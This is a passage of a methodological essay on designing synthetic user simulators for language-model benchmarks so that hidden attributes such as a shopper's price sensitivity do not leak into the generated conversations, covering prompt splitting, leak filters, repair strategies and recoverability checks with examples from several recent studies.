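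The tested model doesn't have the table either, so it can't infer that an 80-dollar limit means 7 rather than 6 or 8. Giving it the table would turn the test into a lookup exercise. Habits like these therefore work better in tests that ask the model to choose a suitable response, or to rate price sensitivity as low, medium or high, than in tests that ask for the exact level.

If a generator also writes the responses, the level needs to be hidden from it too, because a response written from the level can state it. A response written from the same three habits as the conversation can repeat the conversation's wording, as in "this battery is within your 80 dollars", and a word comparison would then find the right answer. It is safer to write the responses from other habits that go with the same level, such as how the shopper feels about extended warranties.

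### Who writes the habits

People can write the habits by hand. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives each simulated user twelve behavioural traits, scored from 0 to 1. A program sorts each score into a low, medium or high band, and each band has a hand-written line of guidance for the prompt. Three lines per trait are quick to write and check, but every score in the same band gets the same line. If the high band started at 7, shoppers at 7 and 10 would behave alike.

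Rules can also combine traits. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), a user with a cost sensitivity of at least 0.70 and a patience of at least 0.60 gets the line "Compares options carefully". Combining the two makes sense because a thrifty but impatient shopper might just take the cheapest laptop. The line is rather vague, though, since it would also suit a rich perfectionist and stays the same as cost sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 1.

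A language model can do the translation when there is too much to write by hand. Nair and colleagues used one to stop simulated film fans from repeating titles from their viewing histories. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to five films that a user had watched and had it describe the user's taste without naming any. For example, *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* became a preference for "character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity". When the simulator had the raw histories, nearly all of the 100 responses they examined contained titles from them. When it had the summaries instead, a manual check of 100 samples found none.

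The simulated users also mentioned a wider range of films with summaries than with raw histories. Item entropy, a measure of that variety, rose from 6.415 to 9.269, compared with 10.067 for real users. Some of this increase may come from prompt tuning, because the paper reports the same 9.269 for its complete method, which also tunes the prompts automatically, and one tuned prompt includes a request for films from at least four continents. Llama 3.3 70B without the tuning scored 7.626.

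Three habits at each of ten levels make 30 lines for one trait, or 600 for twenty traits. Whoever writes the habits, one person can check all 600 for leaks before generating any conversations.

### Giving the generator one fact at a time

A generator that receives all three habits at once may state them all in the shopper's opening message. Some systems avoid this by controlling what information the generator receives at each turn.

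*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interview 345 simulated psychiatric patients, who cover 23 disorders. Before the interviews, GPT 5.5 turns each symptom in a patient's profile into one first-person sentence about daily life, with no clinical terms. It does the same for how long the illness has lasted and what it has disrupted. The sentences draw on the patient's job, education and a stressful event such as a change at work, so two people with the same symptom describe it differently.

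Each reply in the interview then takes two model calls. The first picks the one profile item that the doctor's question is about, or none. The second writes the reply from that item, its prepared sentence, the conversation so far and a few facts about the patient, but doesn't receive the patient's other symptoms. If no item matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or reports not having noticed anything of the kind.

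Indirect evidence suggests that the patients don't simply state their diagnosis. With GPT 5.6 Terra as the patient, the five models playing the doctor identified the right disorder in 41 to 76% of interviews. If patients often named their disorder, even the weakest doctor should have done better than 41%.

In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) give each hidden fact an opening condition and a level of trust that the clinician must reach. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. The model that writes the patient's replies receives a fact only after both conditions are met. The work is still in progress and has no results yet.

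For the shopper, the condition could be that the assistant has mentioned refurbished or used models. The generator would receive the habit about refurbished laptops only after that. A tested model that never raised the subject would miss that evidence, which is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well the model asks questions.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents CoShop, a shopping test built around this idea. Each simulated user has a target item, such as a garment, a film or a book. A program keeps a *preference state*, a list of the item's features on which the user has formed a preference so far. In the fashion version, the list starts with about four features out of an average of 37. A question from the assistant is enough to add some features, but others require an example or a technical explanation. The model gpt-oss-120b writes the user's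 messages from the current list, so it can't reveal a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

This draws on a small study in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Each saw questions about ten features and could answer them or ask for help. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once.

Once a preference is on the list, the generator receives its value with instructions to paraphrase it. For films and books, the program first makes exact figures less precise. For example, it rounds a film's running time up to the next half hour and replaces its release year with a pair of decades. Saracay and colleagues did this to stop users from asking for a film with revenue of exactly 1.3 million dollars. The method suits quantities that shoppers mention, such as a budget. It would help less with a price sensitivity score, because a 7 would become "high", which is still a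 label.

### How the label gets through anyway

The split fails if the translation step passes the label on. A model asked for the habits of a shopper rated 7 might write, "As a 7 out of 10 on price, she compares several shops." The generator then receives the same number, while the builder believes it has been removed. "She is highly price-sensitive" is almost as bad.

Shin and colleagues' own prompt has this weakness. It gives the generator a sentence with no clinical terms, but the prompt's first line names the patient's disorder and a later line forbids the generator to name it. The prompt therefore limits which symptoms the generator receives, but relies on a ban to keep the diagnosis out of the conversation. The equivalent for the shopper would be to write "You are a shopper with a price sensitivity of 7" above the three habits.

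Labels can also return after the translation step has removed them. The automatic tuning used by Nair and colleagues rewrote one persona's liking for detective series and added *Columbo* as an example, although the summaries were meant to keep titles out of the prompt. File names and profile names can also reveal the label. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* names one of its profiles "budget_conscious", and a program that printed such a name above a shopper's habits would give the generator the label.

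A summary of the conversation can also reintroduce hidden facts. Mohta and colleagues use a separate model call to summarize what the patient has already said, and they add this summary to the prompt for later replies. Before this call, they remove unreleased facts from the patient's profile so the summary can't include them.

Background details can hint at an attribute without naming it. In the fashion version of CoShop, the persona includes the user's average and maximum past spending, and the generator receives this persona when answering questions. The user could therefore hint at a budget before price enters the preference state.

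The best place to search for all of these is the generator's finished prompt, because searching only the habits would miss anything the program adds later. If the prompt contains the level, the scale's name or one of its labels, the split has failed, even if the first few conversations look clean.

### Two layers and a self-check

*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures the effect of withholding information. It splits each simulated patient into two layers. One layer talks to the doctor and contains only what a patient could report, such as symptoms, medical history and personality. The other holds the diagnosis and test results, and releases the results only through a simulated laboratory. A self-check compares each reply with what the patient is allowed to know, and revises or rejects replies that reveal too much.

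The researchers tried to extract hidden information in 100 cases. They put six questions to each simulated patient, asking for the diagnosis, examination results or the complete medical record. This gave 600 replies for each version of the simulator. They then used a word search to flag replies that seemed to disclose the hidden information.

| Version of the patient | Replies with any suspected disclosure | Disclosure of results when asked about tests | Replies with a refusal |
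|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Two layers, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One layer, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Two layers, self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

Withholding the information cut disclosures by about a fifth, and the self-check alone cut them by nearly half. If each had the same proportional effect when combined, the rate would be

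47.2% × (36.8 / 47.2) × (25.5 / 47.2) = 19.9%.

The actual rate was 5.7%, so the two work much better together. One possible reason is that the self-check needs a clear record of what the patient is supposed to know. A single simulator that holds the whole medical file may treat a test result as something the patient can mention.

When the patient had no access to hidden information, 36.8% of replies still disclosed something. This figure isn't a rate of copying, because the measure also counts findings that the case doesn't support, such as a test result the patient makes up, and a model may guess the diagnosis from the symptoms.

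The same could happen to the shopper. A generator that isn't given the level could still have the shopper answer "8, I suppose" when the assistant asks for a rating from 1 to 10. That contradicts the answer key without leaking it, and a tested model that relied on the shopper's answer would lose a point, so the prompt still needs its line about direct questions.

The rise in refusals from 10.0% to 84.7% isn't a fault, because all six questions asked for more than the patient was allowed to know. Ordinary consultations rarely cause such refusals. Chen and colleagues examined 98 consultations, with 393 questions to patients, and found only two cases where the doctor asked for an unavailable diagnosis or test result. Few other replies looked like refusals, and most of those expressed normal uncertainty, for instance about a symptom or a medicine.

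This problem would come up more often in a shopping test. A good shop assistant may well ask how much price matters, while doctors seldom ask patients for laboratory results. A patient who is asked can say that the laboratory has them, but a shopper who refused to discuss price would seem strange. The shopper's self-check should therefore replace a rating with a remark about the purchase.

### What the split costs

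With a table of habits, translation takes one lookup per conversation and no extra model calls. Choosing what to release at every turn takes more computation. Each patient reply in DIPSY requires two model calls. CoShop needs separate calls to find the assistant's questions, match them to features, answer them and judge any recommended items. Mohta and colleagues first had a language model choose the patient's behaviour, but replaced it with a small learning algorithm to reduce cost and delay.

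Extra steps also introduce errors. In CoShop, the model that interprets the assistant's messages was correct on 74% of questions and 94% of recommended items. A mistake could reveal a preference the assistant hadn't asked about, or withhold one it had properly asked about. Saracay and colleagues tried removing this step by making assistants name the relevant feature in a fixed format. The assistants then did much worse because they often invented feature names.

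Three habits also can't cover every situation. If the assistant offers an extended warranty, a generator that isn't given the level may answer like an average shopper, or even a carefree one. Every such answer weakens the evidence for a level of 7. Patients in DIPSY avoid inventing symptoms by expressing uncertainty or denying them. One of three clinical psychologists counted the denials as errors and gave the patients an average of 3.93 out of 5 for keeping to their profiles, while the others gave 4.87 and 4.75. For the shopper, it would be better to send the warranty question back to the translation step, which has the level and can supply a new habit.

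The habits can also become a code for the hidden value. If every shopper at 7 has an 80-dollar limit for the battery, "80 dollars" is another way to write 7. A tested model can't infer this from one conversation, but a model trained on solved examples could learn it.

*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* shifts each trait score slightly at random before sorting it into a band, so that its simulated users don't look like duplicates. The program could vary the shopper in a similar way, by taking each habit from a randomly chosen row of the table within two levels of the true one. A shopper at 7 might then have the battery limit of a 6, the patience of a 9 and the attitude to refurbished laptops of an 8.

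Someone who knew the whole table and the rule could narrow this shopper down to a 7 or an 8, the only levels within two of all three rows. In general, one habit leaves five possible levels. With three habits, the highest and lowest rows are 2.4 levels apart on average, which leaves

5 − 2.4 = 2.6 possible levels.

Two habits would leave 3.4 and five would leave 1.8. With three, even a perfect reader could name the exact level only about 49% of the time, ignoring the ends of the scale, which is another reason not to score exact levels. Three habits is a reasonable compromise because each extra habit narrows the range by less and gives the generator more to fit in.

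Wording can reveal the hidden attribute even when the habits vary. Shin and colleagues worried that a doctor model might recognise a disorder from stock phrases, so they measured how varied the language was in groups of 15 patients with the same disorder and in groups of 15 with different disorders. The same-disorder groups were 78 to 93% as varied as the mixed groups, depending on the measure. Some reduction is natural because patients with the same disorder share symptoms.

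An average like this could still miss a stock phrase that every shopper at level 7 uses and nobody else does. Listing the phrases that appear in most conversations at one level and rarely at the others is a more direct check. If a phrase comes from the wording of a habit, writing several versions of that habit should keep the phrase from identifying the level.

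## Filtering and rewriting leaked text

Some leaks occur even with a careful prompt, and a generator that never receives the level can still have the shopper state one. A builder who finds leaked text can drop the item, generate it again, delete the leaking words or have a model rewrite the sentence. All these repairs depend on a filter to find the leaks, and no filter finds them all. Filtering can also distort a test, mainly because some levels leak more often than others.

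### Four ways to repair a leak

Suppose a shopper whose hidden price sensitivity is 7 out of 10 writes, "I need a laptop for college. On price I'm a 7 out of 10. Is last year's model any cheaper?"

| Repair | Result | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | The conversation leaves the test | Conversations are short and cheap | Levels that leak often become rare in the test |
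| Generate again | The same prompt produces a new message | Leaks are occasional accidents | A prompt that causes leaks will cause more of them |
| Delete the words | "I need a laptop for college. Is last year's model any cheaper?" | The leak has a sentence to itself, and other cues remain | The remaining text may contain no cue or make no sense |
| Rewrite the sentence | "I need a laptop for college, without paying for extras. Is last year's model any cheaper?" | The leak is part of a long conversation worth saving | The new sentence may state the level in other words |

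Discarding every finished conversation that contains a leak wastes more text as conversations get longer. If each message independently has a 5% chance of leaking, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of 20-message conversations are clean, so a builder has to generate about 56 messages for every 20 kept. Checking each message before the conversation continues, and regenerating only those that leak, takes about 21 messages.

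In a live test, the filter has to run before the assistant receives the message, as ClinVerse's self-check does. Once the assistant has read "I'm a 7", its reply may repeat the number, and editing the shopper's message won't change that reply. Repairing a finished conversation therefore requires searching the assistant's replies as well.

When a draft fails to reflect the intended attribute, Peng and colleagues alternate between having GPT-4o improve it and having it write a new one without referring to the old. Gradual improvement often works, but some drafts are hard to improve and are better replaced. The same alternation would suit leaks, since a single mention of a rating is easy to edit out, but a conversation that discusses the rating for several turns probably needs replacing.

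The prompt for rewriting a leaked message doesn't need to include the shopper's level. Asking a model to "convey a 7 without saying so" would repeat the conflicting task that caused the leak. It is safer to give the model the message, the rule against ratings and labels, and one of the shopper's habits, such as the 80-dollar limit for a better battery. The rewritten message could also contain a leak, so it has to go through the leak filter too.

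### How many leaks remain

Suppose 30% of drafts leak, and a filter catches 70% of the leaks without rejecting any clean drafts. Out of 100 drafts,

- leaks that the filter catches: 0.70 × 30 = 21
- leaks that it misses: 30 − 21 = 9
- clean drafts: 70
- leak rate among the drafts kept: 9/79 = 11%.

A filter that catches most leaks still leaves one in nine items leaked. Replacing the 21 rejected drafts with newly generated ones doesn't change this rate, but rewriting the rejected drafts would lower it to 9% if every rewrite succeeds.

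For any initial leak rate p and any filter that catches a share r of the leaks, the remaining leak rate is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

To cut the share of leaked texts from 30% to 1%, the filter would have to catch 98% of the leaks. Starting from 5%, it would need to catch only 81%. A better prompt lowers the starting rate, so it is worth improving the prompt before trying to perfect the filter.

A second filter helps only if it catches leaks that the first one missed. After a text search, a judge model can recognise phrases that the search patterns didn't cover. If it caught 70% of the nine remaining leaks, 2.7 would be left among 72.7 drafts, a leak rate of 3.7%. This estimate is optimistic, because a leak that escapes one filter is often unusual and may escape the other.

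Checking that the attribute comes through can partly undo the filtering, because leaked drafts are more likely to pass the check. In the earlier example, where 20% of drafts leaked, a filter that catches 70% of leaks would lower the rate to 7% on its own, but only to 16% with the check added.

### Levels that leak more often than others

If half of the drafts leak at level 10 but only a tenth do at level 5, a filter that removes every leak would leave 50 of 100 drafts at level 10 and 90 of 100 at level 5. In a test with only these two levels, a program that always answered 5 would then be right 64% of the time, up from 50% before filtering. These leak rates are invented, but a generator may well produce "price is a 10 out of 10 for me" more readily than a line that states a 5.

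The remedy is to set a quota for each level and generate conversations until every quota is full. Ending up with 100 conversations at each level would take about 200 drafts at level 10 and 111 at level 5. The quotas should also cover anything else that affects the leak rate, such as the product. When a dialogue conflicts with a user's intended attributes, for example when a child mentions grandchildren, Peng and colleagues remove those attributes from their dataset. After applying any rule of this kind, researchers should count what remains at each value.

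Equal numbers of conversations at each level don't guarantee equal leak rates. If the filter catches only 70% of leaks, 23% of the remaining conversations at level 10 still contain a leak, compared with 3% at level 5. A tested model would then score higher on very thrifty shoppers than on average ones just because it could copy their level more often. A builder who reports results by level should also report leak rates by level.

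Refilling also can't bring back the kind of draft that the filter removes. If the generator tends to state the level when it writes a forceful shopper, the remaining level-10 shoppers will be milder than intended and may look like 8s. Comparing some rejected drafts with accepted ones would reveal this.

A filter can even create a new clue. If it rejects any draft in which a shopper at level 7 uses the number 7, it will also reject that shopper's requests for delivery after 7 pm, while shoppers at other levels can still make them. A conversation that mentions a 7 then can't belong to a shopper at level 7, and a model trained on similar conversations could learn to rule out levels this way. To avoid this, the filter should reject a number only when it is a rating, or reject the same numbers for every shopper.

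### MemPABench's layers

*Why Bother Me Again?* introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that combines prompt rules, several filters and a later audit. Li, Chen and colleagues have Gemini 3.8 Flash play four users. Each user has 28 hidden settings, made up of 14 attributes, such as reply length, each set separately for work and personal life. The tested assistant has 99 sessions over four simulated months to learn these settings from the users' reactions.

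Before any conversation begins, a program and two language models check the script of every session, and the researchers read the scripts and the verdicts. One condition is that the user's messages must not name a setting or ask for it. For example, if a scoring session tests how many options the user wants to see, the opening request can't mention a number of options. A script that fails is edited or regenerated based on the reason it failed, then goes through all the checks again.

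Four more layers work during the conversation:

| Layer | In MemPABench | For the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules | The user never declares a preference and reacts only to what the assistant has done | The shopper never gives a rating, and objects to a price only after seeing it |
| Private output | The simulator writes notes and a message in separate blocks, and only the message reaches the assistant | The generator chooses a cue in private notes, which a program removes |
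| Rule-based checks | A program looks for private notes and for terms such as "target setting" | A program looks for ratings, labels and "price sensitivity" |
| Model check | Gemma 4 31B stops messages that stray from the task or reveal information too early | A judge model looks for phrases such as "seven-ish" |

If a message fails a rule-based check, the simulator receives a note about the problem and rewrites the message. After three failed retries, the message is not delivered and the session becomes invalid. These checks rejected 43 messages in the audited runs, while 21,093 messages reached the assistant. The 43 rejections don't measure how often the simulator wrote messages declaring a preference, because the checks mainly target fragments of its instructions and private notes.

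After the experiments, Li, Chen and colleagues audited the 48,754 sentences that the simulated users had written:

1. A program flagged suspicious sentences, such as those that named an attribute or combined the name of a setting with "I'd rather". In the short scoring sessions, it also flagged references to earlier sessions.
2. The researchers added a random sample of unflagged sentences. They also searched all the text for one common request, that the assistant check with the user before sending a message.
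3. Claude Opus 5.5 read each selected sentence along with the start of the assistant's preceding reply.
4. People reviewed about 300 of the sentences, including all those that the model had marked as possible leaks.

The model read 1,839 sentences, and the audit found no leaks. Of these sentences, 1,032 commented on the assistant's latest reply, 21 turned such a reaction into a general request, and the other 786 concerned the task or matched a search by chance.

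The result is reassuring but doesn't prove that there were no leaks. Finding none in a random sample of 450 unflagged sentences is compatible with a leak rate of up to 0.7% (by the rule of three, 3/450). That would be about 300 leaks among all the unflagged sentences, though the other layers make so many unlikely. The result also depends on the definition of a leak, because a check of the wording alone might count some of the 21 general requests as leaks.

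The benchmark's scores don't settle the matter either. With the best memory system, the tested models chose the right setting 59% of the time, compared with 45% for guessing. They were almost always right when the prompt gave them the setting, so stated settings might have produced much higher scores. But the other three memory systems rarely retrieved any relevant preference, so a low score could also reflect poor retrieval.

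Li, Chen and colleagues also removed a clue that a search for stated preferences would miss. They based the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, so a model that recognised a character could guess that user's preferences. To prevent this, they replaced the names, workplaces and places but kept the personalities and ways of speaking. A model guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly when given the original identities. With the anonymised profiles it guessed 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. A before-and-after test like this is a good check on any rewrite, because it measures whether a model can still infer the answer from the remaining text.

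### Separate judges for stated and implied values

Kaneko and colleagues built two filters that treat stated and implied values differently. They study privacy, where the aim is to stop an observer from learning about the user. In a preference test, the observer must be able to infer the attribute, so their results apply only by analogy.

Claude Sonnet 5 serves as two judges. The *direct judge* decides, without access to the true values, whether a message states or confirms a value of one of the user's 24 attributes, in any wording. The *inferable judge* receives the true values and decides whether the message, together with the conversation so far, makes some values substantially more likely than others. In samples of 200 messages, half of them flagged, the direct judge agreed with human verdicts in 92% of cases and the inferable judge in 88%.

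The *direct filter* rejects a message if the direct judge flags it, and the *strict filter* rejects it if either judge does. The simulated user then writes a new message from the same conversation. The prompt includes a note that the previous message disclosed an attribute, but not the rejected text. Every message passed within nine retries. Human annotators rated the naturalness of 100 retried messages and 100 that had passed on the first try, and the ratings didn't differ significantly.

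Each filter also comes with a matching instruction in the user's prompt, so the results show the combined effect. With the direct filter, stated values fell 95%, from 6.0 to 0.3 per 1,000 words written by users whose assistant had memory. Ranges and cues rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.4. A preference test needs this pattern of far fewer stated values with no loss of cues. The direct judge missed the stated values that remain.

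Filtering also made the assistant's replies worse. The table gives averages for two open models. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier sessions.

| Condition | Attributes inferred correctly | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no filter | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
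| No memory, no filter | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The strict filter cancelled out the benefit of memory, presumably because the details that reveal something about a person are often the ones an assistant needs. In a shopping test, it would reject the question about last year's model along with "I'm a 7 out of 10", leaving no clues from which to infer the preference. The direct filter suits a preference test better, but it still lowered the quality of the replies, so a builder shouldn't compare one model's score on filtered conversations with another's on unfiltered ones.

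The direct filter also made users less likely to correct the assistant when it relied on a wrong value from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these errors without a filter but only 3% with it, since a correction usually states the true value. The share of errors that reappeared in the next set of inferences rose from 33% to 52%. The same could happen if an assistant told a shopper at 7, "Since money is no object, I'd suggest the premium model." The filter should allow a correction about the purchase, such as "That's more than I wanted to spend."

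Refusals can also reveal an attribute. Under the direct filter, users without health insurance declined to discuss the subject in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for insured users. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so this is only an association, but it suggests checking whether the shopper's refusals vary with the hidden level. If only shoppers at 9 or 10 avoid a question about price, avoiding it reveals their level almost as well as stating the number would.

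A builder can judge separately whether a text states an attribute and whether it conveys it, then combine the two judgments into a score. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a rubric for personalised replies, which deducts three points for listing the user's details just to show understanding and one point for ignoring the user's interests or profession when they matter. A builder who ranks drafts, or trains a generator on such scores, could likewise penalise a stated level more heavily than a missing cue. The smaller penalty is still necessary, because without it a shopper who never mentioned price would get a perfect score.

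### When the ordinary word is the answer

Deleting or rewriting a leak works only if the text can convey the attribute in some other way. The text often can't do this in *STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which tests diagnostic systems with a simulated examiner that answers questions using real hospital records. The hidden attribute is the patient's main diagnosis. The examiner's prompt forbids it to name or imply any disease. A model with a second prompt then removes every disease name from the answer, by deleting it or substituting a neutral phrase such as "a mass".

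The researchers audited this step with 500 questions, including 100 designed to extract the diagnosis. A judge model counted an answer as a leak only if it named the patient's main diagnosis. The examiner leaked it in 14 answers (2.8%) before the removal step and in eight (1.6%) after it. The step caught six of the 14 leaks (43%), but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%. Four of the eight remaining leaks came from the questions designed to extract the diagnosis.

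In all eight, the finding had the same name as the diagnosis. They involved fractures of the rib, shoulder blade and thigh bone, an aortic aneurysm, and syncope (fainting). An examiner can describe pneumonia through a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray, but the X-ray finding for a broken rib is the fracture itself. Changing "fracture" to "break" would only produce a trivial variant, and removing the finding would leave nothing to diagnose.

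Li, Pu and colleagues remove all disease names, whatever the patient's diagnosis, so a missing name doesn't reveal the answer. But this can also remove useful background. For instance, a history of cirrhosis makes liver cancer more likely, but the prompt lists "cirrhosis" among the names to remove.

Price sensitivity rarely causes this difficulty, because shoppers can show it in many ways. The difficulty is more likely with a preference such as "wants a refurbished laptop", since a shopper can hardly ask for one without saying so. Rewriting won't help there, so the builder can either leave that preference out or keep it for testing how well the assistant asks questions.

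## Checking that the attribute still comes through

Besides filtering out leaks, a builder has to check recoverability, meaning how well a reader can infer the hidden attribute from the text, and whether the shopper still behaves like a person. A shopper who writes only "I need a laptop for college, thanks" would pass a leak filter, but her message doesn't show how much price matters to her. A shopper who complains about the cost in every message would also pass, but readers will take her for a 10 even if her hidden level is 7.

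### Testing with readers who don't know the answer

The basic test is to give the cleaned conversations to readers who haven't seen the generator's prompt and have them guess the level. Language models can read the whole data set, and people can read a sample. *Say Something Else* (2026), a study of privacy, contains a suitable prompt for the models. It has the reader give a best guess for each attribute from the passage alone, along with its confidence and a one-sentence reason. The reasons are worth checking, because a reader who cites "seven-ish" has found a leak that the filter missed. The prompt also lets the reader answer that there is no basis for a guess, which helps to identify empty conversations. The reader should still guess in these cases, so that the builder can compare its accuracy with chance.

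Ordinary language carries too little information to identify one level out of ten, so scoring the guesses as low (1–3), medium (4–6) or high (7–10) is fairer. With equal numbers of conversations in each band, random guessing is right 33% of the time. Two other versions of the conversations help to interpret the result. The figures here are invented.

| Version | Correct band | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
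| Cleaned conversation, with the shopper's rating added | 97% | The readers understand the scale |
| Cleaned conversation | 65% | The level comes through without a statement |
| Conversation by a generator that received the shopper's background but no habits | 36% | The background doesn't give the level away |

The last row matters because readers rely on stereotypes. On *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark of implied preferences, leading models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against one. If most students in the shopper data set are thrifty, a reader could do well by guessing that every student is thrifty, without using anything they write about price. Assigning levels independently of background prevents this.

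Readers also shouldn't know the intended level. When Peng and colleagues showed reviewers each dialogue with its intended attribute, the reviewers judged that 92.0% of the dialogues reflected it. In a separate test, two people saw only the dialogues and a list of possible attributes, and 62.0% of the values they inferred were right. Random guessing would have scored 2.0%, GPT-4o scored 65.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.2%. The two people had a harder task than the reviewers because they also had to work out which type of attribute each dialogue reflected, and they got 73.2% of the types right. But agreeing with an answer is also generally easier than finding it. For the same reason, the inferable judge from Kaneko and colleagues, which is given the true values, would overstate recoverability in a preference test.

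Some objections from Peng and colleagues' reviewers show how weak a cue can be. In one dialogue, a user says that "my girlfriends" like a certain app, which is supposed to reveal that she is a woman. In another, a user compares a checklist to the script of a blockbuster, which is supposed to reveal an interest in films. Peng and colleagues reply that women use "girlfriends" for their friends more often than men do, and that people tend to draw metaphors from subjects they know. That is a fair defence of a cue, which only has to make a value more likely. But plenty of people who rarely watch films talk about blockbusters, and the test marks any other answer wrong. Checking how often blind readers infer the right value is a better way to settle such cases than arguing about each one.

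A cue can also point to a different attribute. Another of their users asks for free apps "so I can plan without spending extra", which is meant to indicate a low income. In the shopper data set, the same sentence would indicate price sensitivity. Readers should guess the shopper's income as well. If their guesses about price sensitivity follow income more closely than the hidden level of price sensitivity, the cues convey the wrong attribute.

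### Recovering personality from life stories

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, tested recoverability with the personality scores of 290 real people. The scores came from a questionnaire with 60 items on six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The procedure had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores, along with some biographical facts, into a description of about 1,000 words.
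2. GPT-4.1 played that person in a life-story interview with 24 questions, which produced about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire for the person.

The correlation between the recovered and original scores averaged 0.750, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. Scoring the descriptions directly gave 0.882, so turning them into stories lost a little information. For comparison, when people retake a longer version of the questionnaire after 13 days, the typical correlation is 0.887. Other generators and scorers gave similar results, though the weakest generators averaged about 0.64.

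A correlation of 0.750 is less precise than it may sound. If price sensitivity were spread evenly over ten levels, it would have a standard deviation of 2.87, and even the best straight-line prediction would have a typical error of

2.87 × √(1 − 0.75²) = 1.9 levels.

A shopper at 7 would often come across as a 5 or a 9.

Wigler and colleagues only partly rule out that the stories named the traits instead of implying them. They compared every sentence, in 2.3 million words of text, with the 60 questionnaire items and found no pair that shared more than 70% of its distinct words. But a sentence such as "I've always been an anxious person" would pass that check, and the stories contained an average of 7.9 self-descriptions that overlapped in theme with the questionnaire. Two of the interview questions also invite such statements by asking how others see the speaker and what patterns the speaker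 notices in the story.

In a second check, a model removed all biographical details from the descriptions, and other models then tried to match each story to the right one of five descriptions. Two of them succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the generator had written the stories from these descriptions, so any trait words it copied would have helped with the matching. A stronger check would delete every sentence where the narrators describe their own character, then score the stories again. Until someone does that, 0.750 should be treated as an upper estimate of how well the stories imply the traits.

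Some evidence suggests that the stories do more than name traits. People with high emotionality scores got stories that moved more between happy and unhappy episodes, and their moods also varied more across their real conversations. Both correlations were weak (0.303 and 0.170), but a generator is unlikely to produce that pattern by copying a label.

The matching test also supports using independent models as readers. Gemini 3 Flash matched 95.2% of the stories, but Wigler and colleagues suspect that it had an advantage because it had removed the biographical details from the descriptions itself. No people scored the stories, so the study doesn't show whether a human reader would recognise the same traits.

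High recoverability isn't always a good sign. Wigler and colleagues list earlier studies that inferred personality from text by real people, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53. They note that these correlations aren't directly comparable with their own results, because their generator wrote the stories to express a personality, while personality is only one of many influences on real text. A test built from such stories would probably be easier than inferring traits from what people write.

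A correlation also misses consistent errors, and can be perfect even if every shopper reads as two levels thriftier than intended. In the life-story study, the descriptions made people seem about half a point too honest and humble on a five-point scale, which the average correlation of 0.750 doesn't reveal. A builder should therefore report, for each level, the average guess and how widely the guesses vary. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which simulated students with different degrees of ADHD, suggests, only as a hypothesis, that partial and borderline profiles may be the hardest to simulate reliably. This agrees with what Molchanova and colleagues found for middle personality scores.

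### Scoring recoverability and leakage together

A generator that leaks more will usually have higher recoverability, so a builder who compares generators on recoverability alone may choose the leakiest one. Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, combine the two measures. Their test is based on a party game. A model receives a list of up to 12 related words and a secret word from the list, and writes a clue of at most five words. Two readers then judge it:

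- The informed reader knows the secret and has to pick the clue out of a set that includes five decoys, written without knowledge of the secret.
- The uninformed reader sees the clue and the list and has to pick the secret word.

Each result is the probability p that the reader gives to the right answer, corrected for the chance level c:

corrected result = (p − c) / (1 − c).

This is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect performance, and Avsian and Heck count anything below chance as 0. The informed reader's result measures usefulness, the uninformed reader's measures leakage, and the clue's score is

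usefulness × (1 − leakage).

For the secret word "hat", "rabbit" is a good clue because someone who knows the secret will think of a magician, but someone who doesn't may not. For "dog", the clue "fetch" had a usefulness of 100% and a leakage of 99.9%, so its score was close to zero.

| Source of the clue | Usefulness | Leakage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3% | 33.8% | 59.2% |
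| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2% | 59.2% | 34.9% |
| Synonym of the category | 31.5% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5% | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| Synonym of the secret word | 75.7% | 71.0% | 12.3% |

Among the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the most useful clues, but they scored lower than a plain synonym of the category. People did far better than any model, though the comparison favors them because Avsian and Heck used the best of three human clues for each word. The readers in these comparisons were language models. When people replaced the uninformed reader, an individual was right 44.6% of the time, and the most popular answer among five people was right 68.4% of the time. A human recoverability test should therefore specify whether it scores single readers or a vote.

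The method needs one change for a preference test, where a reader who doesn't know the answer is supposed to infer it. The uninformed reader should instead be the matching script, which knows nothing about shoppers. The informed reader becomes a person or model who understands shoppers but hasn't seen the level. A conversation that the script can settle then scores 0, and any other conversation scores its recoverability. For a whole data set,

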